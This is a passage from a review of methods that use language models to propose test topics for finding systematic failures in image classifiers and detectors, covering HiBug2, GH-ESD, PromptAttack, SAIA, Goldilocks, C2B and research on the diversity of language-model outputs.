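General knowledge works well here, but these datasets are easy tests of it. Waterbirds and CelebA were standard examples of bias long before Llama 2, so its training data may have included discussions of them. GH-ESD's prompt for Waterbirds also describes the images as birds cut out of photographs and put on different backgrounds. The figures also come from several papers with different target models, so small differences mean little.

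#### HiBug2's predictions

A better test is to have a language model predict weaknesses that nobody planted. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) did this as part of a larger system. It has GPT list attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, along with possible values, called tags. GPT draws partly on its general knowledge and partly on comparisons between pairs of pictures from the dataset. HiBug2 then tags every picture and searches for combinations of tags on which the target model does badly.

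For ResNet-18 on five kinds of bear, the search found 1,086 combinations of three tags with accuracy at least 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy. Many of these overlap, and some are probably due to chance. In a separate test, ResNet-18 was right about 78% of the time. At that rate, a random group of ten pictures, the smallest size HiBug2 accepts, would fall at least 20 points below average about 5% of the time.

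Chen and colleagues then predicted further weaknesses in two ways. In one, they took combinations with known errors and replaced a tag with a similar one. In the other, they gave GPT the list of attributes and tags, but no information about the target model, and had it propose combinations likely to be difficult. The table shows how far average performance on the predicted combinations fell below overall performance.

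| Source of predictions | Bear classification | Human poses | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |
| Known errors | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |

GPT's predictions were clearly better than chance in all three tasks, since randomly chosen combinations should have roughly average performance. The predictions relied partly on the dataset, which supplied some of the tags, as well as on GPT's own knowledge. Giving GPT the known errors helped it find far more severe weaknesses for cars and pedestrians, but it did better without them for bears.

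The opposite result would have been less surprising, because the four object detectors that Chen and colleagues tested had very similar weaknesses. Their worst combinations overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for the three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues attribute the overlap to difficulties in the task itself, which should be predictable from general knowledge. GPT could apparently predict that some pictures would be hard for any detector, but not which ones would be hardest. With only 20 predicted combinations per object, though, the averages could be quite unstable.

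### GH-ESD's test of language-model knowledge

The most direct test of a language model's knowledge of failures is a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. They built it from 21 types of detection failure that three experts had named, such as missed baby faces and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Four object detectors made these mistakes on about 12,000 pictures of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding every example of each type, both for these failures and for a similar list of 21 failures in segmentation, where a model has to trace an object's outline.

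For each type of failure, the score is again the fraction of the ten best-matching examples that belong to it.

| Source of topics | Score |
|---|---|
| FACTS, a later relative of Domino | 0.28 |
| GH-ESD, data-driven topics only | 0.21 |
| GH-ESD, knowledge-driven topics only | 0.62 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 |
| GH-ESD, both kinds of topic | 0.73 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the knowledge-driven topics without seeing any pictures, yet they scored about the same as HiBug2, which uses pictures from the dataset. This is good evidence that topics from general knowledge need not be superficial.

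GH-ESD derives its data-driven topics from captions of sampled pictures, whether or not the detector got those pictures wrong. Their low score (0.21, against 0.62 for topics from general knowledge) therefore doesn't show that general knowledge works better than studying errors. FACTS does study errors, but it was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it works on whole pictures. Zhang and colleagues had to mark a picture as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong.

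The two kinds of topic complement each other, with only 14% overlap between the patterns they describe. However, combining them was almost certain to produce some increase, because only the best topic for each type of failure counts, and having more topics raises the chance of a good match.

The results vary widely between failures. All ten examples were correct for baby faces, dumpsters and watches that a detector should have recognised as clocks. For cars with open doors that detectors mistook for trucks, the best topic was about freight cars, and only four of its ten examples were correct. On the segmentation list, GH-ESD had a useful topic for every type of failure except surfboards on land. This omission is surprising because AdaVision's request for "unexpected places" should produce topics like that.

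#### What a recall of 0.90 means

Zhang and colleagues compared the topics themselves with the experts' list of 21 types of failure. GH-ESD's topics covered 19 of them (a recall of 0.90), and HiBug2's covered about 15 (0.71).

Gemini judged the matches one topic at a time, picking the entry on the list with the same meaning or answering that there was none. The recall of 0.90 therefore covers only failures that three people had already noticed and described. Failures that experts can easily describe are probably also easy for a language model to think of, so recall over all of the detectors' failures is likely to be lower.

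This benchmark can't show that a language model finds what people miss, because it leaves out every mistake that isn't on the three experts' list. About 27 of GH-ESD's 102 topics matched nothing on the list and counted as wrong. Some may be useless, but others may describe real failures that the experts overlooked. To find out, someone would have to test them against the detectors' original mistakes.

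## Does it help to feed the results back to the language model?

AdaVision prompts GPT-3 with the topics that have the highest failure rates to get similar ones, and a person picks what to try next. Several newer systems run this loop without the person. They tend to find more failures than a topic list written once without feedback, but some of the extra failures come from making the tests more complicated, and the search can produce scenes that nobody will ever encounter.

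### PromptAttack: a search planned in advance

The main advantage of a fixed search is that the tester knows what it will cover. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a fixed search called PromptAttack. Experts, rather than a language model, choose several dimensions and list possible values for each, and a template turns each combination into a caption for Stable Diffusion. For minivans, the dimensions were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.

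Testing all of them at 16 pictures each would take about 300,000 pictures. PromptAttack instead uses combinatorial testing, a shortcut from software testing, to pick a set of combinations in which any three values from different dimensions appear together at least once. For the minivans, 1,230 combinations were enough. The set is certain to include an orange minivan seen from behind in snow, for example, but perhaps in only one size and against one background. The tests could therefore miss a failure that occurs only when four or five particular values appear together.

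The combination most often mistaken for a snowplow was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labeled 300 of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow". Changing only one feature of an ordinary minivan picture didn't mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the lack of a plow on the front.

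They also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. VGG16, an older classifier, labeled eight of them snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B labeled six. ConvNeXt-B had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures. Sixteen photographs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but a tester who had looked only at generated pictures would have wrongly concluded that ConvNeXt-B rarely makes this mistake.

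To see how much the planning matters, Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures from the caption "An image of a car." and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. The rarest combination made up less than one in 10,000 pictures. When the captions named the combinations, each made up at least one in 200. But PromptAttack can't test anything the experts left off their lists, and it generates as many pictures of harmless combinations as of promising ones.

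### SAIA: an agent that checks its own conclusions

SAIA is the AI agent from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. It looks for features that a target model depends on, which aren't quite the same as blind spots. If a detector gives lower scores to vases without flowers, empty vases are a blind spot only if the scores fall far enough for the detector to miss many of them. SAIA works as follows:

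1. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looks at the pictures that the target model scores highest and proposes features that might explain the scores.
2. It writes short programs that generate or edit pictures, run the target model on them and display the scores.
3. When the experiments seem to agree, it states a conclusion, such as "the model relies on flowers".
4. A separate copy of the language model turns the conclusion into a prediction. It writes ten captions that should score high and ten that should score low. All twenty include the object, but only the first ten include the feature.
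5. An image generator draws the pictures and the target model scores them. If the two averages aren't far enough apart, the agent studies the mismatches and goes back to step 1 with new hypotheses.

The agent can go through ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

A conference poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows the agent examining a suit detector. The agent first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. The check in step 5 contradicted this, because some suits in offices scored low and some suits elsewhere scored high. In the next round, the agent compared men with women and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. This prediction held, and in the poster's examples, images predicted to score high scored 0.65 to 0.75, while those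 predicted to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27.

#### Tests with planted dependencies

SAIA's developers built 130 detectors with known dependencies, which cover 18 kinds of feature such as colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each detector combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for the feature. If the object is there but the feature is missing, the score becomes:

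score = (1 − α) × ordinary score

For example, suppose a bird detector depends on a beach in the background, and a particular bird would normally score 0.8. If α is 0.9, the same bird scores 0.08 away from the beach. If α is 0.5, it scores 0.40, and the dependency is harder to notice.

The developers measured how well each conclusion predicted which of 20 new pictures would score high and which low. SAIA's predictions improved over the rounds for both values of α and became better than those of three alternatives: a method that only describes the highest-scoring pictures, a similar agent called MAIA that doesn't check its conclusions, and the best of ten separate MAIA runs. The comparison with ten runs shows that extra attempts alone don't explain SAIA's advantage.

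SAIA's own check is very similar to this test, so some of the improvement may come from the agent learning to pass it. The developers also had GPT-4 compare SAIA's conclusions and a rival's with the planted dependencies. GPT-4 preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. By that measure, the check helps only modestly.

#### When two features matter

Ten more detectors each had two planted features. Five gave a full score only when both features were present, for example when a bench was wooden and on a beach. The other five gave a full score when either feature was present. The table shows how many features each agent found.

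| Detector needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either feature | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either feature | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA found both features in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its developers think the second figure is low because the agent stops once it has found one feature. However, that explains only one of the second group's four incomplete results, since the agent found neither feature in the other three.

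A more likely reason is that changing one thing at a time reveals nothing when either of two features is enough for a full score. A wooden bench on a beach keeps its full score if the agent moves it to a city, because it is still wooden, or if the agent makes it metal, because it is still on a beach. SAIA concluded that this detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is a reasonable guess from the pictures but leaves out the beach.

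Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes a related trap. In a simplified model, the object and each accompanying feature add to the evidence for the right label, or subtract from it if they point to another label. Suppose the object contributes 4 and two features contribute 3 each:

- both features point to the right label: 4 + 3 + 3 = 10
- one feature points to the wrong label: 4 + 3 − 3 = 4
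- both features point to the wrong label: 4 − 3 − 3 = −2

The answer is right as long as the total is above zero, so changing either feature alone doesn't cause a mistake. A search that stops when no single edit changes the answer would therefore stop too early. But one edit lowers the total from 10 to 4, so a search that tracks the score would detect the effect. Alavi recommends continuing until no edit changes the score more than edits known to be irrelevant do.

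The orange minivan may be an example, since ViT-B/16 made the mistake only when several features changed together. A search that changed one feature at a time and looked only for wrong answers could have stopped before finding the mistake, but PromptAttack's fixed plan included the combination.

Watching the score wouldn't be enough for SAIA's "either" detectors, because their scores don't change until both features are gone. The agent would have to remove the first feature from every picture and then search again. Alavi's own method, PEEL, does something similar. After finding a dependency, it retrains the target model on edited pictures in which that feature no longer predicts the label, then looks for the next dependency. In simulations of the simplified model, this kind of search found the dependencies in order of strength 94% to 98% of the time.

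#### Dependencies that go against expectations

SAIA's predictions were less accurate when the planted dependency ran against a common association, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to men or a glasses detector that responds more strongly to young people, though they still improved from round to round. The developers attribute the lower accuracy to the usual associations the language model has absorbed, which limit its hypotheses and may bias it toward confirming those associations. This is a serious weakness for finding blind spots, because human testers are also likely to overlook surprising dependencies.

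The image generator can make the problem worse. Given the caption "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man, so the agent had few images of women in ties for comparison. The developers tested the effect of this bias using a tie detector that depended on the wearer being a man, and controlled how often the generator drew men. SAIA found the dependency every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the people drawn were men.

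#### Real models and real photographs

SAIA also examined two widely used models. It concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The developers then compared average scores on real photographs with and without the features it had named:

| Target model and label | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
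|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences went in the predicted direction. The two for YOLOv8 were much larger in real photographs. A drop from 0.49 to 0.07 could easily make a detector miss people. The differences for CLIP were smaller in real photographs, and the one for wine glasses almost vanished. The teacher result may not be a fault, since people would also struggle to recognise a teacher outside a classroom.

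### Goldilocks: building on the hardest caption

The Goldilocks method of Sivakumar and colleagues uses feedback more simply. Its language model never sees a score or an explanation of what went wrong. It sees only the caption that survived the previous round:

1. GPT-6 Luna writes ten edited versions of a caption. An image generator draws those that pass the text filter, and an object detector removes pictures in which it can't find the labelled object.
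2. ResNet-50, the weakest classifier in the study, looks at the remaining pictures. The program keeps the caption whose picture gave ResNet-50 the highest loss, which means roughly the one where it was least confident of the right label.
3. The program locks that edit, and GPT-6 Luna adds another one to the caption. The search runs for three rounds.

In the published example, a dragonfly first acquired a blurred pond background, then tiny orbiting planets, and finally a porcelain teacup to perch on.

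Sivakumar and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 45% in image classification and 23% in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. For four ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy was 77.0% in the first round, 49.5% in the second and 24.0% in the third. In another of their experiments, which apparently used the same components, third-round accuracy was 31.6%, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

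Eight stronger classifiers also lost accuracy on pictures selected with ResNet-50. Repeating the search with five other classifiers in place of ResNet-50 gave similar results. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny pixel changes or changes in visual style did no better than the standard version.

Goldilocks pictures were harder than some collections that people had assembled to be difficult. Average accuracy was 27.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because they cause mistakes, and 22.6% on third-round Goldilocks pictures with the same labels.

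#### The comparison with LANCE

Sivakumar and colleagues also ran LANCE, the method that edits real photographs, on the same source images. To make the comparison fairer, they kept whichever LANCE edit was hardest for ResNet-50. On most of the test collections, accuracy was lower on Goldilocks pictures than on LANCE's after one round, and far lower by the third.

Only the first-round comparison with LANCE is fair, because LANCE's pictures have one edit each and third-round pictures have three. LANCE's edited photographs also give better evidence of what caused a mistake, so lower accuracy doesn't make Goldilocks the better test.

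#### Feedback or clutter?

It is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from feedback. Each round contains about five or six pictures per source photograph, which suggests the accuracy figures cover all the accepted pictures, not just the hardest ones. If so, the first-round figure is for an ordinary list written without feedback. Accuracy falls much further in the next two rounds, when the feedback starts, but the pictures also become more crowded. A dragonfly sharing a picture with planets and a teacup would probably be harder to classify even if the additions were random. Locking a random caption in each round and comparing the results would separate the two effects.

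The edits that troubled every model provide some more evidence. Sivakumar and colleagues ran the search with six different classifiers and looked for pictures that all six found hardest. They then checked how three other models did on those pictures, compared with other versions of the same source image:

| Added element | Pictures that all six found hardest | Change in the other models' accuracy (points) |
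|---|---|---|
| hot-air balloon | 569 | −11.9 |
| room | 353 | −2.2 |
| telephone booth | 166 | −9.4 |
| chandelier | 114 | −2.4 |
| ceiling | 78 | −3.0 |

Some additions rarely made a picture the hardest. Few of the hardest pictures showed a salt flat, for example, and the other models were 8.3 points more accurate on those.

The two elements with large effects, balloons and pay phones, are also the two with ImageNet labels, while rooms, chandeliers and ceilings have none. As with the bicycle under a balloon, the classifier may have correctly named the added object instead. The search seems to have found this same quirk of the scoring many times. A tester could remove much of this effect by banning additions that have their own ImageNet label, or by accepting either answer.

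### A direct comparison of fixed and adaptive questions

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of feedback. The researchers kept the same 1,000 ordinary photographs and changed only the questions. One small vision-language model wrote questions about each photograph, a second copy of it answered them, and a larger model judged whether each question was valid and each answer correct.

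The first model then learned from the results by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Its reward for a question was:

reward = a × (new meaning + new wording) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and a and b are fixed weights. A question therefore gets a positive reward only if it is valid and the answer is wrong, and it gets a larger reward if it differs from earlier questions. The "new wording" part counts how many earlier questions began with the same two words.

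| How the questions were written | Wrong answers to valid questions |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no feedback | 32.2% |
| A second prompt that includes the first answers | 39.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% |
| Training on existing hard questions, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% |

Just putting the earlier answers into the prompt helped, and training the model helped about twice as much. The trained model found failures involving more kinds of skill than the untrained one (126 versus 109), but it missed some kinds of question that the simpler methods had produced, such as questions about clouds.

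Without the rewards for variety, the share of wrong answers rose to 66.7%. But most of the questions followed a few patterns, such as starting with "How many", and they covered only 108 skills. A team that judged its search only by the failure rate would have preferred this version, even though the team would have learned less about the model.

The questions also became longer and more indirect during training. One asked about a traffic light identified only by its position relative to a train and a stop sign. A person might get that wrong too, so some of the gain probably comes from convoluted wording. Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers for the table, and human raters agreed with it about whether an answer was wrong only 75% of the time. More complicated questions are probably harder to mark, which could inflate the gain further.

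### Do these searches drift towards scenes nobody will meet?

Nothing in a search that rewards difficulty keeps its topics close to everyday life. For example, a company that makes a camera app for naturalists doesn't need to know how the app handles a dragonfly surrounded by tiny orbiting planets, and working on that failure leaves less time to test photos of dragonflies in long grass.

The wording of the Goldilocks prompts makes this drift more likely. The first-round prompt specifies edits that are "unusual yet physically plausible". In later rounds, the prompt specifies only a "highly distinct" element that will further distract from the scene. The planets appeared in the second round, the first without the plausibility requirement.

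Sivakumar and colleagues reply that their perplexity filter keeps the captions plausible. The filter removes captions that a language model finds too surprising, with a limit of 80. But perplexity is an average over the whole caption, so ordinary words can offset strange ones. Suppose a caption has ten tokens with a perplexity of 40, and the next edit adds six tokens with a perplexity of 150. The new caption's perplexity is:

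exp((10 × ln 40 + 6 × ln 150) / 16) ≈ 66

It passes, although the added phrase alone would be far over the limit. A fluent sentence can also describe an impossible scene. When Sivakumar and colleagues analysed image features, they found that the pictures moved further from real photographs with each round, though they stayed closer than sketches and artworks do. Their study with human raters doesn't show whether the pictures are realistic, because the raters only identified the objects in each one.

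#### When a strange scene is a fair test

Whether implausible pictures matter depends on what the tester wants to know. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses them deliberately to test whether vision-language models report what a picture shows or what such pictures usually show. Its tests include chairs with five legs, mugs made of fur, and a warehouse shelf where a bagel has replaced a roll of masking tape. A model that reports tape on that shelf has made a real mistake, even though a bagel is unlikely to be there.

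SABRE uses the results to select tests, but doesn't feed the results back to the language model that writes the tests. GPT-5.4 turns a written task description into plans for pictures and questions, and image models draw or edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash tries to answer the questions, and the program discards the tests that Gemini passes. People check all the remaining tests, because a wrong answer may be due to a badly drawn picture or a faulty question.

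Six models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored between 17.8% and 31.3% on the 400 cases that were kept. These scores show how hard the selected cases are, but they don't measure how often models fail on unusual scenes in general. Lan and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning for at least four of the six models and limited answers to a few words, so the models might do considerably better in normal use.

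When one object had been swapped for another, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified the new object as present in 86 of 100 pictures but never correctly identified the old one as missing. Gemini had selected the tests, so its score of zero on the missing object isn't surprising. But GPT-5.4, which had not selected them, was right about it in only 3 of 100 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 33.

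Lan and colleagues also checked whether the errors occurred because the pictures were generated. They edited 20 real photographs to change the number of parts on an object, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of them (30%), compared with 26 of 100 generated pictures (26%). The similar rates are only weak evidence against that explanation, because the test used just 20 photographs and both sets had been edited in similar ways.

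#### Keeping an adaptive search realistic

Plausibility matters more for a detector in a car or a classifier in a factory. The simplest way to keep new phrases plausible is to repeat the request for plausible edits in every round and measure each phrase's perplexity separately.

If a classifier fails on a complicated caption, such as the dragonfly with the pond, planets and teacup, the tester can also remove one element at a time and see whether it still fails. If it fails on a dragonfly perched on a teacup, the absurd caption has led to a topic that could occur in real life. The tester should also remove elements in pairs, since a mistake may depend on two of them together.

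Searching for real photographs is a useful final check. Metzen and colleagues found 16 photographs that matched their orange minivan, so that scene does occur, however rarely. A failed search doesn't prove that a scene never occurs, because some dangerous situations are rarely photographed. In that case, someone who knows where the target model will be used has to judge whether the topic is worth keeping.

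## What do generated topics miss?

Generated lists miss many known weaknesses, and some of their topics are useless as tests. The most detailed figures come from C2B, because Guimard and colleagues compared its findings with weaknesses they could measure from human annotations.

### Known weaknesses that C2B missed

Guimard and colleagues used two collections of photographs. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 labels such as "brown hair" or "young". When they tested a classifier on one label, they treated the other 39 as possible influences on its accuracy. ImageNet-X adds 16 labels to ImageNet photographs to describe how a picture differs from a typical one, such as in pose, background or texture.

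For each known weakness, C2B scored a hit if it found the weakness and got the direction right, and a false hit if it got the direction wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises brown hair less often on people who wear glasses. If C2B reports that glasses make the classifier more accurate, that is a false hit and would send a tester to the wrong pictures.

The table gives the results as percentages of the known weaknesses. The ImageNet figures are for ResNet-50.

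| Task and method | Hits | False hits | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, B2T | 4.5 | 3.1 | 92.3 |
| Faces, C2B with Bing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
| Faces, C2B with Conceptual 12M | 10.8 | 7.8 | 81.5 |
| Faces, C2B with CelebA's own photographs | 11.7 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet, B2T | 2.4 | 2.2 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet, C2B with Bing | 7.8 | 8.5 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, C2B with Conceptual 12M | 11.2 | 11.3 | 77.5 |
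| ImageNet, C2B with ImageNet's own photographs | 8.3 | 9.6 | 82.1 |

On ImageNet, false hits were about as common as hits for the other three classifiers as well.

Most of the misses happened before C2B collected any pictures, because Llama never proposed the weakness. With the collections' own photographs, C2B missed 81% of the known weaknesses for faces, and Llama's omissions accounted for 71 of those 81 percentage points. For ImageNet, C2B missed 82%, and omissions accounted for 67 points. The later steps also did badly. When a known weakness was on Llama's list, C2B scored a hit only 40% of the time for faces and 25% for ImageNet.

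Judging by one published list, Llama tends to leave out details of facial features. The ten attributes it generated for "brown hair" were lighting, pose, expression, accessories, facial hair, skin tone, background clutter, image quality, age and gender. These are sensible, but none covers noses, lips, eyebrows or bags under the eyes, which CelebA also labels.

#### Does strict matching explain the misses?

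Some of the misses are probably differences in wording, because the matching program required a similarity of at least 0.9. The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* shows how much the results depend on that number. These figures are for C2B with the collections' own photographs:

| Required similarity | Faces: hits / false hits / missed | ImageNet: hits / false hits / missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.1 / 3.1 / 90.9 | 2.7 / 2.7 / 94.6 |
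| 0.90 | 11.7 / 7.4 / 80.9 | 8.3 / 9.6 / 82.1 |
| 0.80 | 21.1 / 16.8 / 62.2 | 23.0 / 24.8 / 52.3 |

Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.8 reduces the miss rate by 19 percentage points for faces and 30 for ImageNet, but many of the new matches are wrong. For example, the program matches "pale skin" with "dark skin tone" (similarity 0.88) and "5 o'clock shadow" with shaded lighting (0.81).

The new matches also look like chance. For faces, the looser requirement raised hits and false hits by 9.4 points each, although C2B had been right about direction more often than wrong at 0.9. If most of the new matches had been real, hits should have risen more than false hits. Strict matching therefore probably explains only a small part of the misses for faces.

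It is harder to tell what generated topics miss on ImageNet, because C2B's directions were no better than chance at 0.9 either. The ImageNet-X labels are also a poor fit. One label is for unusual colour, for example, while Llama names particular colours such as green, so the program can fail to match two descriptions of the same weakness.

#### The comparison with B2T

B2T, the keyword method of Kim and colleagues, uses words from captions to describe a classifier's mistakes. It needs labelled photographs to identify them. C2B uses no labelled photographs, but it found two to three times as many of the known weaknesses as B2T did for faces, and three to five times as many for ImageNet. It had more hits than B2T at all three similarity requirements.

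C2B's lead could come simply from proposing more possible weaknesses, so Guimard and colleagues also measured what share of the reported weaknesses matched known ones. For faces, about 13–14% of the weaknesses C2B reported matched a known one in the right direction, compared with 7% for B2T. For ImageNet, the shares were about 3% for C2B and less than 1% for B2T.

The result for faces is fairly convincing. For ImageNet, C2B's lead mostly disappears if false hits count against it. With Conceptual 12M, C2B had slightly more false hits than hits for all four classifiers, while B2T had slightly more hits than false hits. C2B would give a tester more conditions to look into, but the tester would have to measure each one again.

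Guimard and colleagues reply that the annotations are limited, so a weakness without a match may still be real. About 68% of the weaknesses that C2B reported for faces, and 82% of those for ImageNet, had no match in the annotations, and the researchers treat these as new discoveries. Some are plausible, such as ResNet-50 doing worse on minibuses at night. Others come from chance or from topics that could never have been fair tests.

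C2B's results of 29% and 33% may be low because it used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a short prompt. GH-ESD used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a much more detailed prompt and covered 19 of 21 groups of failures that experts had named. The benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but C2B's results are clearly not the best a language model can do.

### Topics that can't be fair tests

A topic is invalid if even a perfect target model would appear to fail on it, or if it just restates the label. C2B's proposals include both kinds, such as "shield absent" for the label "shield" and age for the label "young", even though a correct classifier wouldn't label old people as young.

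Such topics may be rare in the full list, but they rank near the top of the results. The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* shows the ten strongest findings for each of the four ImageNet classifiers, and 15 of these 40 are about whether the object is present at all. Three of the ten strongest findings for the face classifier restate the label: it predicts "young" more often for young people, "young" less often for old people, and "smiling" more often for people who smile.

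This happens because C2B ranks its findings by the size of the accuracy gap, and hardly any real weakness produces a gap as large as removing the object does. A tester with time for only ten findings would waste much of that time on meaningless ones.

Other cases are less clear. Another of the strongest findings is that the face classifier does badly at recognising brown hair on senior citizens. That might be a real weakness, or a search for older people with brown hair might return many people whose hair is grey.

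The filter that Guimard and colleagues suggest should be easy to build for the obvious cases. The program that compares wording gives "young" and "age: young" a similarity of 0.98, so it could flag any attribute whose value nearly repeats the label. A second request to a language model could catch topics like "shield absent" by checking whether the label is still correct for every picture that fits the description.

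This kind of filter will sometimes remove a good topic, such as "folding bicycle", which nearly repeats the label "bicycle" but is still a good test. It is safer to have a person review the flagged topics and the top results.

### Repetition within and between lists

A tester who has used up a list of topics and runs the prompt again tends to get much the same list. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 language models 1,100 requests that have many good answers, such as suggesting a name for a horse. Each model answered each request ten times without seeing its earlier answers. Two answers counted as different if someone who had seen one would still benefit from seeing the other.

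On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers in ten attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Larger models were often more repetitive than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers and the largest gave 3.0. The exact numbers matter less than the pattern, because all of these models are now old and the counts of different answers come from a classifier that agreed with people 79% of the time.

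*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people who rate answers during training. Raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, so training on their ratings pushes models towards typical answers. This is a particular problem for testers looking for blind spots, who want untypical answers.

#### Asking for more without starting again

A model repeats itself less when its earlier answers stay in the conversation. In one *NoveltyBench* experiment, three leading models had this context and had to give a different answer each time. Their answers became roughly as varied as those of eight human writers, though all eight were researchers at the same university. Rewording the request, or telling the model to be original, helped only slightly.

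A request for a list has the same advantage, since the model writes each item after the previous ones. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as possible and collected 50 per question. On questions from real users, a model chosen at random gave about 28 different answers in 50. The model with the best overall score gave about 43, but the average quality of its answers was lower.

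Lists also bring out ideas that models rarely give as single answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. If the same is true of test topics, unusual ones are more likely to appear near the end of a long list than in ten short ones.

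According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods that add variety to a small set of answers start to produce repeated answers when someone keeps asking for more.

#### Do different models think of different things?

Using a second model may not help much, because different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The paper warns that combining models may not add variety if they have similar training.

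These similarities overstate how much the answers repeat each other. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Across a range of requests, 20% to 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Much of that similarity comes from answering the same request, since both answers share a topic, a style and a rough length. Pairs of answers in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Neither study has a reliable human comparison, and people may repeat each other too. They have called time a river since antiquity, and human testers might well all begin with snow, fog and darkness.

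Liu and colleagues' results suggest that pooling models helps a little at best. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its different answers, as a share of the highest possible total. On questions from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%, while the two best models, giving 25 answers each, together scored 25.6%. On a smaller set of questions written by researchers, the pair scored slightly lower than the single model (45.6% against 47.0%).

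Choosing the best model separately for each question would have raised the score on real users' questions to 33.0%, but nobody knows in advance which model that is. A tester with only a handful of labels could try several models on each and keep the best list.

#### Remedies

The most promising way to fill gaps in topic lists is to divide up the possibilities before asking for topics. *SimpleStrat* does this for questions with several correct answers and reports up to five times better coverage. C2B's attributes and the three axes in Goldilocks already divide topics in a similar way. A tester can go further by making a separate request for each division, such as ten topics about weather and then ten about damage to the object.

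*Verbalized Sampling* asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then choosing among them at random according to those probabilities. A tester could adapt this by asking how likely each suggested scene is to appear in an ordinary photograph of a bicycle and keeping the unlikely ones. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank common scenes above rare ones.

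Another approach is to have the model reason in other languages and answer in English. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this made answers more varied, especially with languages that the model represents very differently from English. Mixing several languages increased the variety further.

Changing the style of the request adds less variety than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective ones cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas, weighted by how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts can make a single product idea more unusual, but different models still propose similar ideas, mostly digital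 technology. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* finds that changes to prompts and sampling don't add enough variety to book reviews and computer code.

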